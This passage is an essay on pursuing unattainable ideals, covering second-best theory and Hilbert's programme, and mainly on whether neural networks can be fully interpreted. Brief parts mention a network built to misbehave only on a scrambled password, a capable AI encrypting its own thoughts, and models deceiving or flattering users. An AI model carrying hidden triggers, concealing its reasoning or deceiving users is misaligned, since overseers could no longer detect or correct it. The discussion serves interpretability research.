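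His example doesn't support this last claim. In his model, both ideal balances are given by the same equation, f = 2e²s², so no society could meet one without meeting the other. Lipsey's tax example is a better illustration, because the government could follow the ideal rule for the third good but does better by breaking it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the theorem reveals much about ideals in general. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, he argues that we should describe an ideal in terms of things that are good in themselves. If each of these goods contributes separately to the total, and more of it is always better, then the best state we can achieve is also the closest to the ideal. In the cement example, these goods might be clean air and affordable housing. Breaking up the monopoly then takes the country further from the ideal, because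 it loses more in clean air than it gains in housing.

This reply is fair, but it makes "closer to the ideal" mean little more than "better", so a government can't use closeness to find out which policy is better. Some basic goods may also interact. For example, freedom may be worth little to people who are afraid to leave their homes.

Wiens thinks the theorem does not refute the use of ideals as targets, because it applies only if at least one condition of the ideal will remain unmet, and critics have rarely shown this. But when an ideal is known to be unattainable, at least one condition will remain unmet, so anyone who pursues it needs some reason to think that the conditions she can meet are worth meeting without the rest.

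The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that people who have no idea how the conditions interact should follow the ideal rule. Suppose the best setting for a tax is equally likely to be one step above or one step below the setting given by the ideal rule, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. Following the rule then gives a loss of 1. Moving half a step away from it reduces the loss to 0.25 if the direction is right and raises it to 2.25 if the direction is wrong. The average loss from moving is 1.25, so it is better to follow the rule.

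Lipsey replies that this is an argument for staying wherever one happens to be, and real governments are hardly ever at the ideal. He also doubts that losses keep growing faster. Once a tax on peanuts is high enough to stop people from buying them, raising it does no further harm. He concludes that no general rule can replace knowledge of the particular case. That knowledge is easier to get for a narrow aim, such as finding the best place for a bridge to relieve traffic, than for the welfare of a whole country.

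### Hilbert's programme

People who pursue an unattainable aim may also find valuable things that were not part of it. A famous example comes from mathematics. Around 1900, mathematicians found contradictions in set theory, and some, such as L. E. J. Brouwer, came to reject proofs that treat infinite collections as complete. In 1921, David Hilbert proposed a way to keep these proofs and end the doubts for good.

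The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes Hilbert's plan. Mathematicians would first write all of mathematics in a formal language with fixed axioms and rules, so that every proof became a finite string of symbols. They would then show that no proof could end in a contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0", using only finitary methods, meaning elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. For example, we can see that two strokes followed by three make the same row as three strokes followed by two without any theory of infinity.

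Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains how Hilbert hoped to do it. Suppose a proof refers to "the smallest number with property A", which someone might search for without end. We first replace this phrase with 0 throughout. If every axiom the proof uses is still true, we have removed the reference to an endless search. If one of them is now false, the proof must contain some number that does have property A. We can then test the numbers up to that one, find the smallest with the property and put it in place of 0. Either way, the result is a proof in simple arithmetic from true axioms, so it cannot end in a falsehood. A proof with many such phrases is harder, because correcting one replacement may spoil another, so Hilbert also needed to show that the corrections always end.

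In 1928 Hilbert told an international congress that his colleagues had done this for the theory of whole numbers and had nearly done it for analysis, the theory behind calculus. He was wrong about both. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system of axioms containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. All the finitary methods that Hilbert's group had used could seemingly be carried out inside the systems they were studying. A finitary proof that such a system was consistent would therefore have been a proof inside the system, which Gödel had ruled out.

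Strictly speaking, the theorem leaves open whether some finitary methods lie outside every such system, and Gödel at first thought they might. Since about 1934 almost everyone has agreed that the methods Hilbert's group originally accepted cannot get around the theorem. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has argued that there are other ways to express "this system is consistent" in symbols, some of which the system can prove, but they depend on unusual ideas of proof that Hilbert would probably have rejected. The obstacle is logical, but like the limits on the lone grape-picker, it applies only to particular means.

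In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen showed that little more was needed when he proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, by adding a single principle about countdowns to otherwise finitary reasoning. Any countdown from a whole number must end. A countdown through pairs of whole numbers must also end if each step either lowers the first number or keeps it and lowers the second. For example, a step from (2, 1) to (1, 1,000,000) allows a great many more steps, but the countdown still ends because the first number can fall only twice.

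Mathematicians measure the length of such orderings with infinite numbers called ordinals. The whole numbers have length ω and the pairs have length ω². Gentzen needed an ordering of length ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Peano arithmetic can prove that countdowns end for each smaller ordinal, but not for ε₀, so no smaller one would have been enough.

Gentzen considered his principle indisputable. Others put the limit of finitary reasoning much lower, and Zach thinks it may be impossible to justify the principle by finitary means. Somebody who seriously doubted ordinary arithmetic would probably also doubt countdowns of length ε₀. Hilbert's goal of settling the matter once and for all was a threshold, and his programme never reached it.

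Later logicians did secure part of mathematics in the way he wanted. Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson studied a system strong enough to prove many theorems of analysis, such as that a continuous curve over a closed interval has a highest point. Any simple general equation about whole numbers that can be proved in this system also has a finitary proof. Other basic theorems of analysis need stronger systems for which this is not true. For mathematicians who value each theorem they can justify in this way, the benefit is closer to proportional to the progress made.

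### Would the gains have come anyway?

The by-products were probably worth more than these partial successes. Zach (2006) lists several. To make consistency proofs easier, Gentzen invented natural deduction, a set of logical rules close to the way mathematicians argue. Hilbert's group also asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement follows from the rules of logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, and for his proof Turing described an imaginary machine that became the standard model of a computer. Even Gödel discovered incompleteness while trying to prove analysis consistent.

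We can't credit Hilbert's aim with all this without knowing what logicians would have done otherwise, and they would probably have done some of it anyway. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had already put much of mathematics into symbols by 1913. The American logician Emil Post, who started from their work and didn't belong to Hilbert's group, came close to Gödel's first theorem in the early 1920s. In 1936 he independently described a machine much like Turing's.

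Mathematicians more plausibly owe the second theorem to Hilbert's aim. Few people would have asked whether a system can prove its own consistency if Hilbert had not made consistency proofs so important. John von Neumann, who had worked on the programme, heard Gödel announce his first theorem in 1930 and soon derived the second himself, then learned that Gödel already had it. The exactness of Hilbert's aim also mattered, because nobody could have proved a vague aim such as "to make mathematics more secure" impossible.

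This is not a general argument for pursuing the impossible. In 1921 nobody could have known that Hilbert's programme would lead to a theory of computation, and we remember it partly because it turned out so well. Einstein's thirty-year search for a unified theory produced nothing comparable. Other projects have by-products too, so people choosing what to work on should count only the by-products they expect from the unattainable aim beyond those of the alternatives. They have most reason to expect such extra by-products when the aim requires them to build tools that other people could use, as Hilbert's did.

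*The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation* (Mackereth, 2024) points out that Hilbert's school went on looking for consistency proofs for decades after Gödel's incompleteness proof, and that Gödel published one himself in 1958, using methods that went somewhat beyond finitary ones. Hilbert had asked whether finitary methods were enough, which is a yes-or-no question. His successors instead asked how far beyond those methods they had to go to prove each system consistent, and they could give the answer as an ordinal, which is ε₀ for Peano arithmetic and larger for stronger systems. Each new system they analysed was a result in its own right, even though they no longer hoped to secure the whole of mathematics by finitary methods.

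## Whether a neural network can be completely understood

Gödel could refute Hilbert's programme because Hilbert had stated its aims exactly. People who hope to understand neural networks completely have been less exact, and whether they can succeed depends on what they mean by complete understanding.

In the most demanding sense, completely understanding a neural network means that one person grasps everything it computes at once. An easier standard is that a person can answer any question about the network correctly, given enough time to look things up. It may be easier still if machines store the explanation and people query them. The least demanding standard is that people can make exact claims about a few chosen behaviours on a limited range of inputs.

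ARC has achieved even the most demanding version of complete understanding for its network with 10 weights, whose six formulas fit on a page. So some neural networks can be completely understood, and the dispute is about networks with billions of weights.

### One person who grasps everything

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain a leading AI model briefly enough for a person to grasp. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they write that such a model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person could keep in mind would be about a paragraph long. That is less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

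Whether a neural network can be completely understood depends on more than its size. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers below a million has a trillion entries, yet "multiply the two numbers" explains every one of them. A telephone directory of the same size has no short explanation, because knowing the first million numbers doesn't help anyone work out the next. Language models have learned both rules, such as those of grammar, and a vast number of separate facts, such as the birthplaces of minor poets. An explanation without the facts would omit much of what the model computes.

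Nearly all possible sets of weights one terabyte in size have no exact description as short as one kilobyte, because there are 2 to the power of 8 trillion such sets and only about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length. A trained network could still be an exception, since training favours weights that follow patterns in the data.

But a paragraph is a very strict limit. Reading a terabyte of text at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 3,800 years. Reading an explanation a thousand times shorter than a model that size would take less than four. The reader would forget most of it, so it is safe to say that nobody will ever hold all of a large language model in mind. This argument is much weaker if the reader is allowed to look things up.

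Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument against settling for a short explanation, which is that it will leave out rare cases. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognise a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved the problem ages ago. Much of a network's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers, and dangerous mistakes often happen in those cases. This is a good reason not to mistake a summary for a complete explanation, but it does not show that a long, complete explanation is impossible.

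They also compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule in the atmosphere. They conclude that researchers should study broad patterns of activity rather than individual neurons and circuits. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that a mechanism need not be small. Biologists explain how hearts work as well as how cells do, and neither explanation has a better claim to be the real mechanism. This supports studying mechanisms, but not the hope of understanding a network completely, because someone can understand a system very well at a large scale and still be unable to predict the details.

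### An answer to any question

One commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* considered an easier goal, in which a person answers one question at a time without keeping the whole network in mind. The commenter thought that this was unattainable too, if the answers have to be certain. Structure anywhere in the network might make an answer wrong, so to be certain the person needs all the detail she was supposed to be able to ignore.

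A network with two neurons shows the problem. Suppose that

output = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Someone who tries only inputs between 0 and 1 will find that the output always equals the input and that the second neuron never activates, and may conclude that the network copies its input. But an input of 3 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and every larger input also gives 1.

Researchers have made mistakes like this with real models. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a team that found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern disappeared when the team used a different collection of sentences.

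The commenter's argument is right about many questions but not all. If the last step of a network squeezes every output into the range from 0 to 1, we can be certain that no output will exceed 1, whatever the values of the other billion weights. A person needs to examine the whole network only if any part of it could change the answer. Unfortunately, this is probably true of the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether a model will ever deceive its users.

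Some questions about a network also can't be answered in practice, even by someone who understands every part of it. An engineer could build a network that misbehaves only when the input contains a long password, and store the password only in scrambled form, as websites do. An expert might find this mechanism and describe it exactly, but still couldn't say which input triggers it, because nobody knows a practical way to unscramble such a password. With unlimited time, the expert could try every possible input, but that doesn't require understanding the network.

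So nobody can answer every question about every possible network in a realistic time, if such scrambling is as secure as cryptographers think. This limit may not matter much for ordinary networks, since training is unlikely to produce a scrambled password by accident. Another commenter under Gao's post worries that a capable AI might encrypt its own thoughts, and then the limit would matter a great deal.

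### Parts that cover for one another

Most people would be happy with answers that are very probably right. The first commenter has become less hopeful about getting them because of self-repair, the tendency of other parts of a network to compensate when researchers switch one part off.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on a language model's attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. When the experimenters switched off one attention layer, another compensated. They had not expected this in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with damage.

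*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. A language model gives every possible next word a score. A head changes this score directly, and also indirectly through the later parts that use its output. Then

self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the right word, but switching the head off lowers the score by only 0.5. The self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 points. A researcher who looked only at the final score would miss three-quarters of the head's direct contribution.

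The measurements covered Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, as it processed a million words and word fragments. Many heads showed self-repair, especially in the later layers, but the repair was rarely perfect. Heads in the last layer showed it too, even though no later layers could compensate for their loss. One reason is that the model rescales its activity just before it computes the scores, so when one contribution disappears, the others count for more.

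The commenter also mentioned negative heads, which lower the score of a word that other parts of the network favour. *The Hydra Effect* reports that some late layers of neurons similarly lower the score of the most likely word. If such a layer lowers the score less when it is already low, the layer will hide part of the damage a researcher has done elsewhere.

Self-repair makes experiments harder to interpret, but researchers can measure it. *The Hydra Effect* showed that switching off one layer usually affects only a few later ones, which narrows down where to look. The greater difficulty is that when parts can compensate for one another, researchers have to switch them off together. A network with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, which researchers could test in an afternoon, but it has about 10³⁰ possible groups. They can't test every group, so they need a more efficient way to search.

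### How hard the search is

There may be no clever way of finding circuits that always works. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons arranged in layers. Language models contain them as components.

In one version of the problem, we are given a network, a single input and a number u. We must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for that input when all other neurons are switched off, or show that none exists. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. For every known method of solving NP-complete problems, the time needed in the worst case grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

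The problem seems to be harder still if the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs. We can easily check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs may take far too long. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps to explain why researchers often find circuits that pass tests on one dataset but fail on another. They also proved that the problem doesn't generally get easier if the network is shallow, or if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest.

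However, some useful versions of the problem are easy. Suppose we want a circuit that reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron essential to doing so. We can switch off the network's neurons one after another until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. The neurons still on form such a circuit, because switching off that last neuron changes the output. In a network with a thousand neurons, this takes at most a thousand steps.

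A circuit found in this way may include hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing, so it is a poor explanation, but it identifies one place where an intervention will have an effect. Adolfi and colleagues note that a popular automated method works in much the same way. This may be why it sometimes finds interesting circuits and why its results vary so much from task to task.

These hardness proofs are about the worst case. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, then no fast method works for every network, but one might still work for every network that anyone trains.

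Training itself is an example. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that finding the best weights for a two-layer network is NP-hard, even if each input consists of only two numbers. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that a similar problem is NP-complete for a network with just three neurons. Yet developers successfully train networks with billions of weights. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* points out, a worst-case result does not imply that every practical case is hard.

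But developers only need good weights, not the best ones. A rough idea of how a network does something may likewise be within a researcher's reach. If she wants to be certain that nothing is hidden anywhere in the network, she needs a complete understanding, so the success of training is less encouraging for her.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far speaks against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find unfaithful circuits. This is a fair criticism of those methods, but weaker evidence about what a better method could do. Adolfi and colleagues also say that their results should not paralyse attempts to interpret networks. For a single input, for example, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic puzzle that existing software often solves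 well, even though the worst cases are hard.

### Several explanations for one network

A search for an explanation of a network's behaviour may find more than one. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical tasks and checked every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

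A network that takes two statements and reports whether exactly one of them is true could work in more than one way. It might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check whether the first is true without the second, and then whether the second is true without the first. Both accounts give the right output in all four cases, so nobody can choose between them by looking at outputs alone.

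Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to match the network's activity at every layer, as well as its output, and they argue that only one ideal explanation does so. But Méloux and colleagues also tested candidate algorithms against the networks' internal activity, and more than one could still fit.

Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be a single right answer. Their example is sparse autoencoders, which divide a network's activity into more or fewer features depending on the settings researchers choose. Researchers often treat this as a flaw because they assume the network has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues suggest a coarse division may be better for one purpose and a fine one for another, just as biologists study the same animal as a set of organs or of cells.

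This seems right when the explanations agree on every prediction, including what would happen if somebody changed the network. It is more worrying when they agree only on the tests people have run. One explanation might be that a model tells users what it thinks is true, and another that it tells them what they want to hear. If the test users all wanted the truth, both explanations would fit the results, and it would be dangerous to treat them as equally good descriptions of the same thing.

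Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations depend on their purpose in another respect, and quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". The most precise explanation would include a lot of noise that doesn't affect anything people care about. Anyone who claims to understand a network completely should therefore specify how large an error still counts as noise.

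### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

An explanation might also be correct and unique but use ideas that no human can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such ideas alien concepts. A network may use many concepts that people don't have yet. People could learn some of these with effort, but they could never learn the alien ones.

The strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the claim that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable AI system. The weak form is the claim that they can understand most of it. Both apply only to systems within some limit of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to others to define. They offer no argument for either form, but they think a convincing argument against even the weak one should lead researchers to consider working on something else.

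The principle resembles the physicist David Deutsch's idea that minds that can understand explanations may be universal, much as any general-purpose computer can run any other computer's programs if it has enough time and memory. But the comparison with computers shows less than it seems to, because a person with enough paper could run a language model by hand, one multiplication at a time, and still have no idea why it gave its answer.

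In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better at finding the program's moves. This is some direct evidence that people can learn at least some of what only a machine had learned before. But the grandmasters were among the best chess players in the world, and the researchers had picked ideas that seemed teachable, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they had to leave out.

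*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of optimism, arguing that networks follow simple mathematical laws. Researchers already have formulas for how a network's performance improves as it grows. They can also solve some simplified networks exactly, and they find similar behaviour in networks trained on different tasks. Because researchers can record every weight and activation, Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, not lack of access.

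If they are right, people can understand a good deal about how networks learn. But Simon and colleagues don't expect to explain everything, which they compare to drawing a map as large as the world. They want a theory of averages and other broad quantities, like the theory that predicts the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Such a theory might predict how often a model makes mistakes without predicting a rare, disastrous one.

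### Exact claims about limited inputs

People may be able to prove something about a network even if they can't answer every question about it. In the network with two neurons, x − 1 is never above zero when x is between 0 and 1. The second neuron therefore outputs zero there, and the first neuron alone gives the right answer. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without anyone having to test them.

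Software can do something similar for larger networks. It calculates, one layer at a time, the lowest and highest values each neuron can reach for a given range of inputs, and ignores any neuron that can't become active within that range. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated search for circuits with provable guarantees.

Simple bounds of this kind tend to become less informative with every layer. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is 0. But a program that tracks only the range of each term, and not the fact that they are the same number, can only place the result between −1 and 1. This imprecision accumulates over many layers, until the program can prove only that the output is between two numbers that are very far apart. More careful methods keep track of how the neurons are related, but they take much longer.

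Researchers also have to choose the behaviour and the inputs in advance, and their findings may not hold for other inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 project at Google DeepMind on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

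### Explanations held by machines

Some of these obstacles exist because too few people are doing the work. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the technical and practical barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI systems at or above human level. A much larger team might solve this problem, as with the lone grape-picker's.

AI research agents could supply that team. They can read descriptions of millions of features, propose explanations and test them day and night. But they would not let anyone remember more, and the results about worst cases and scrambled passwords apply to machines as much as to people. The networks that need explaining are also becoming more capable. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen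 as models grow.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants that specialise in interpreting other models. The assistant, rather than a person, would have the complete understanding, and people would ask it questions. ARC also seeks explanations that computers can use. *Returning to ARC* describes its plan to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect and correct misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An explanation could pass ARC's accuracy test even if no human could follow it.

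But people need a reason to believe the assistant. If it gives a formal proof, a small and well-understood program can check it. If it predicts how a model will respond to a new input, anyone can try that input. The claim that a model contains no dangerous hidden behaviour is the hardest to check. If the behaviour appears on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about one chance in a thousand of finding it. Studying the assistant's own workings would help only if somebody could understand them.

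Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. A computer had checked nearly two thousand cases, too many to check by hand in practice. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many complained that they still didn't know why it was true.

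Whether a machine's explanation of a network counts as understanding depends on the same distinction. People with a reliable AI assistant might be able to predict and control the network well enough to meet Sharkey and colleagues' definition. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a person understands something only if they grasp an accurate explanation of it, and someone can get answers from an assistant without grasping the explanation behind them.

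The best outcome would probably be an explanation that no one could grasp as a whole but that people could follow in any part they chose to examine. People understand airliners this way, with someone who knows each part but no single engineer who knows them all. If nobody could follow any of the explanation, people would have to trust the machine that produced it on its record, just as they now have to trust the network. That might be enough to make a model safer, but it would be odd to say that anyone understood the model.

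### What is ruled out and what is only doubted

For large language models, the four versions of complete understanding have quite different prospects.

| Version | Prospects | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One person grasps everything at once | Unattainable | Human memory |
| A person can answer any question with certainty, given a realistic amount of time | Almost certainly impossible for some specially built networks; doubted for ordinary ones | Hidden structure and the cost of searching for it |
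| Machines hold a complete explanation | Neither achieved nor ruled out | No method yet works even for some networks with a few hundred weights |
| People make exact claims about chosen behaviours | Achievable for short lists of inputs; doubted for wide ranges | Bounds that become too loose, or take too long to compute |

Only the first of these is unattainable for every large model, because of a practical limit that no amount of research on networks will remove. There is a strong case that we cannot have answers that are certain, but we may still find ones that are very probably right. Gao's proposed measures of progress test whether an explanation can replace part of a network without making the network perform worse. A computer can check this even if the explanation is far too long for anyone to remember.

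## Measuring how much of a network has been explained

An unreachable aim can guide research only if researchers can tell whether they are getting closer to it. Most measures of an explanation, like Gao's, test how much worse a network performs after a change that should make no difference if the explanation is right. A perfect score can prove a great deal or almost nothing, depending on which change the researchers make.

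### Copying a network's activity

For a sparse autoencoder, the simplest measure compares the copy ĥ with the original activations h. Barez and colleagues divide the error in the copy by the error one would get from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖².

A perfect copy scores 0. But a network may ignore a large difference in its activations and depend on a small one, so a small error in the copy can still do a lot of damage. Researchers therefore also put the copy into the network in place of the original and measure how well the network still predicts text. If a language model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Its overall loss is the average over many words, and lower is better. Then

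loss recovered = (L_off − L_copy) ÷ (L_off − L_original),

where L_off is the loss when researchers replace the activations with something uninformative, such as zeros.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original network, 2.2 with the copy and 12.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. This can make the explanation seem more complete than it is, because the network with zeros is a very low standard. It does worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which would give a loss of 10.8. If the researchers used average activations instead of zeros, and this gave a loss of 4.0, the same copy would score 90%.

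Comparing the damaged network with weaker models is more revealing. Suppose that doubling the computation used for training lowers a model's loss by 3.4%, roughly what early studies of language models found. Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 then takes almost seven times as much computation, so a network running on the copy is only about as good as one trained with a seventh of the computation. When OpenAI tested a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 in 2024, the copy reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

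An average can also hide the disappearance of a rare skill. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on some skill, and the copy raises the loss on those words from 1 to 6 but leaves the other words unaffected. The original model gave the right word a probability of 37% and the copy gives it 0.25%, so the copy has lost the skill. The average loss has risen by only 0.005, and the loss recovered is 99.95%. That figure is therefore of little use to somebody looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

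Even a score of 100% would not show that anyone understands the features. An autoencoder that could use all its features at once might copy the activations perfectly without explaining anything, so the score means little unless researchers also report how many features are active at a time.

### Switching parts off

Barez and colleagues turn the two ablation tests of a circuit into scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ performance of the whole network)

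sufficiency = performance of the circuit alone ÷ performance of the whole network.

If a network gets 80% of questions right, but only 20% with the circuit removed and 72% with the circuit alone, the circuit's necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.9. A circuit that scored 1 on both would match the full network's accuracy by itself, and the rest of the network would get nothing right without it. The whole network also scores 1 on both, so high scores are only impressive if the circuit is small. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the circuit with randomly chosen parts of the network of the same size. They report that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. One reason is self-repair, which makes a circuit look less necessary than it is.

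*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gets such sentences right about 80% of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

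The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues sorted these 26 into seven classes. For example, some heads suppress the name that has already appeared twice, and others copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit performs like the whole model, leaves anything out or includes anything unnecessary. The results supported their explanation but revealed gaps in it.

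Such results depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they switch off. If they use average activations from sentences of the same kind, the averages still contain whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. The circuit then receives this information without computing it. Averages over all kinds of text contain much less of this information, so they make a harder test.

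Results can also depend on the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits that an automated method found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's connections. A score of 1 means a circuit recovers the whole behaviour, 0 means it recovers none, and a negative score means it does worse than no circuit. A circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. No circuit scored above 0.42 on any sentence pattern, and some scored below 0 even on the pattern used to find them. These scores count against the automated method more than against the circuit of 26 heads, which people assembled from many experiments.

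### Networks built to be understood

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new language models to be easier to explain. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections to trace.

They trained these models on computer code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, meaning it gave the right choice a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training text, which is the harder kind of test. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers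 switched off only the circuit, the model did very badly at the task.

One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the text has to end. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

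The circuit in GPT-2 is far bigger. It has 26 heads, each with 64 channels (the separate lines along which a head carries information), for a total of 1,664. It also leaves the model's layers of neurons unexplained, as Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao thinks the behaviours are roughly similar in complexity, so the difference looks like a lot of progress in three years.

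Some of that progress comes from making the problem easier. Gao and colleagues built their own sparse models to be easier to explain, whereas Wang and colleagues studied a model that had not been designed for that. The three tasks Gao and colleagues studied by hand were also ones whose circuits looked simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. The team has begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translators between the two. In early tests, they changed a feature in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, whose choices shifted in the expected direction.

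The best evidence that the researchers understood something is a prediction they made about another circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close too few brackets. This happened even when they ran the whole model instead of just the circuit, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

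A prediction like this meets Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring understanding by how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with an explanation than without one. But the explanation of the brackets covers only one task. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and hardly any of these connections belong to the circuit.

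### Testing what each part does

Ablation can show that a part of a network matters without showing what it does. Researchers can use causal scrubbing, a method the non-profit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, to test claims about what parts do.

Suppose someone claims that one neuron in the quotation circuit carries only whether the opening mark is single or double. If so, its activation should be interchangeable between any two programs with the same kind of opening mark. The researchers swap these activations at random, do the same for every other part based on its role in the explanation, and run the network. If it performs worse, at least one part was carrying information that the explanation left out. A perfect score means the network performs equally well after all the swaps the explanation permits.

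An explanation can still get an undeserved high score by permitting hardly any swaps. If it treats two programs as equivalent only when they are identical, the swaps change nothing and the score is perfect. The test is therefore more demanding for simpler explanations. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits will need to pass some form of causal scrubbing before anyone can be fully confident in them.

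Another test simulates features from written descriptions of when they are active, such as "words about ships". A language model receives only the description and some text, and estimates how active the feature is at each word. Researchers then replace the network's real activations with these estimates. If the network predicts text as well as before, the descriptions contain everything about those features that the network needs.

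It is hard to describe a neuron well enough to simulate it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic but also seemed to respond in unrelated contexts. The word "boat" was often about to appear in those contexts, but the tool that described the neuron missed this because it looked only at earlier words. A simulation based on "the Titanic" would be wrong in all those contexts. The strength of a feature's activation can also matter, not just when it is active. In the bracket circuit, the strength represents how deeply one list is nested inside another.

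In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied a similar test to single weights. They switched off one weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. Then they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. If switching the weight off everywhere raised the loss by 10 units, and switching it back on where the rule applied left the loss 2 units above normal, the rule recovered 80% of the weight's effect.

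A rule passed if switching the weight on only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and switching it on everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text, since a rule that always applies would recover everything. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules on the text used to write them, on new text, and on ten further samples. On the ten samples, a weight had to pass reliably on average.

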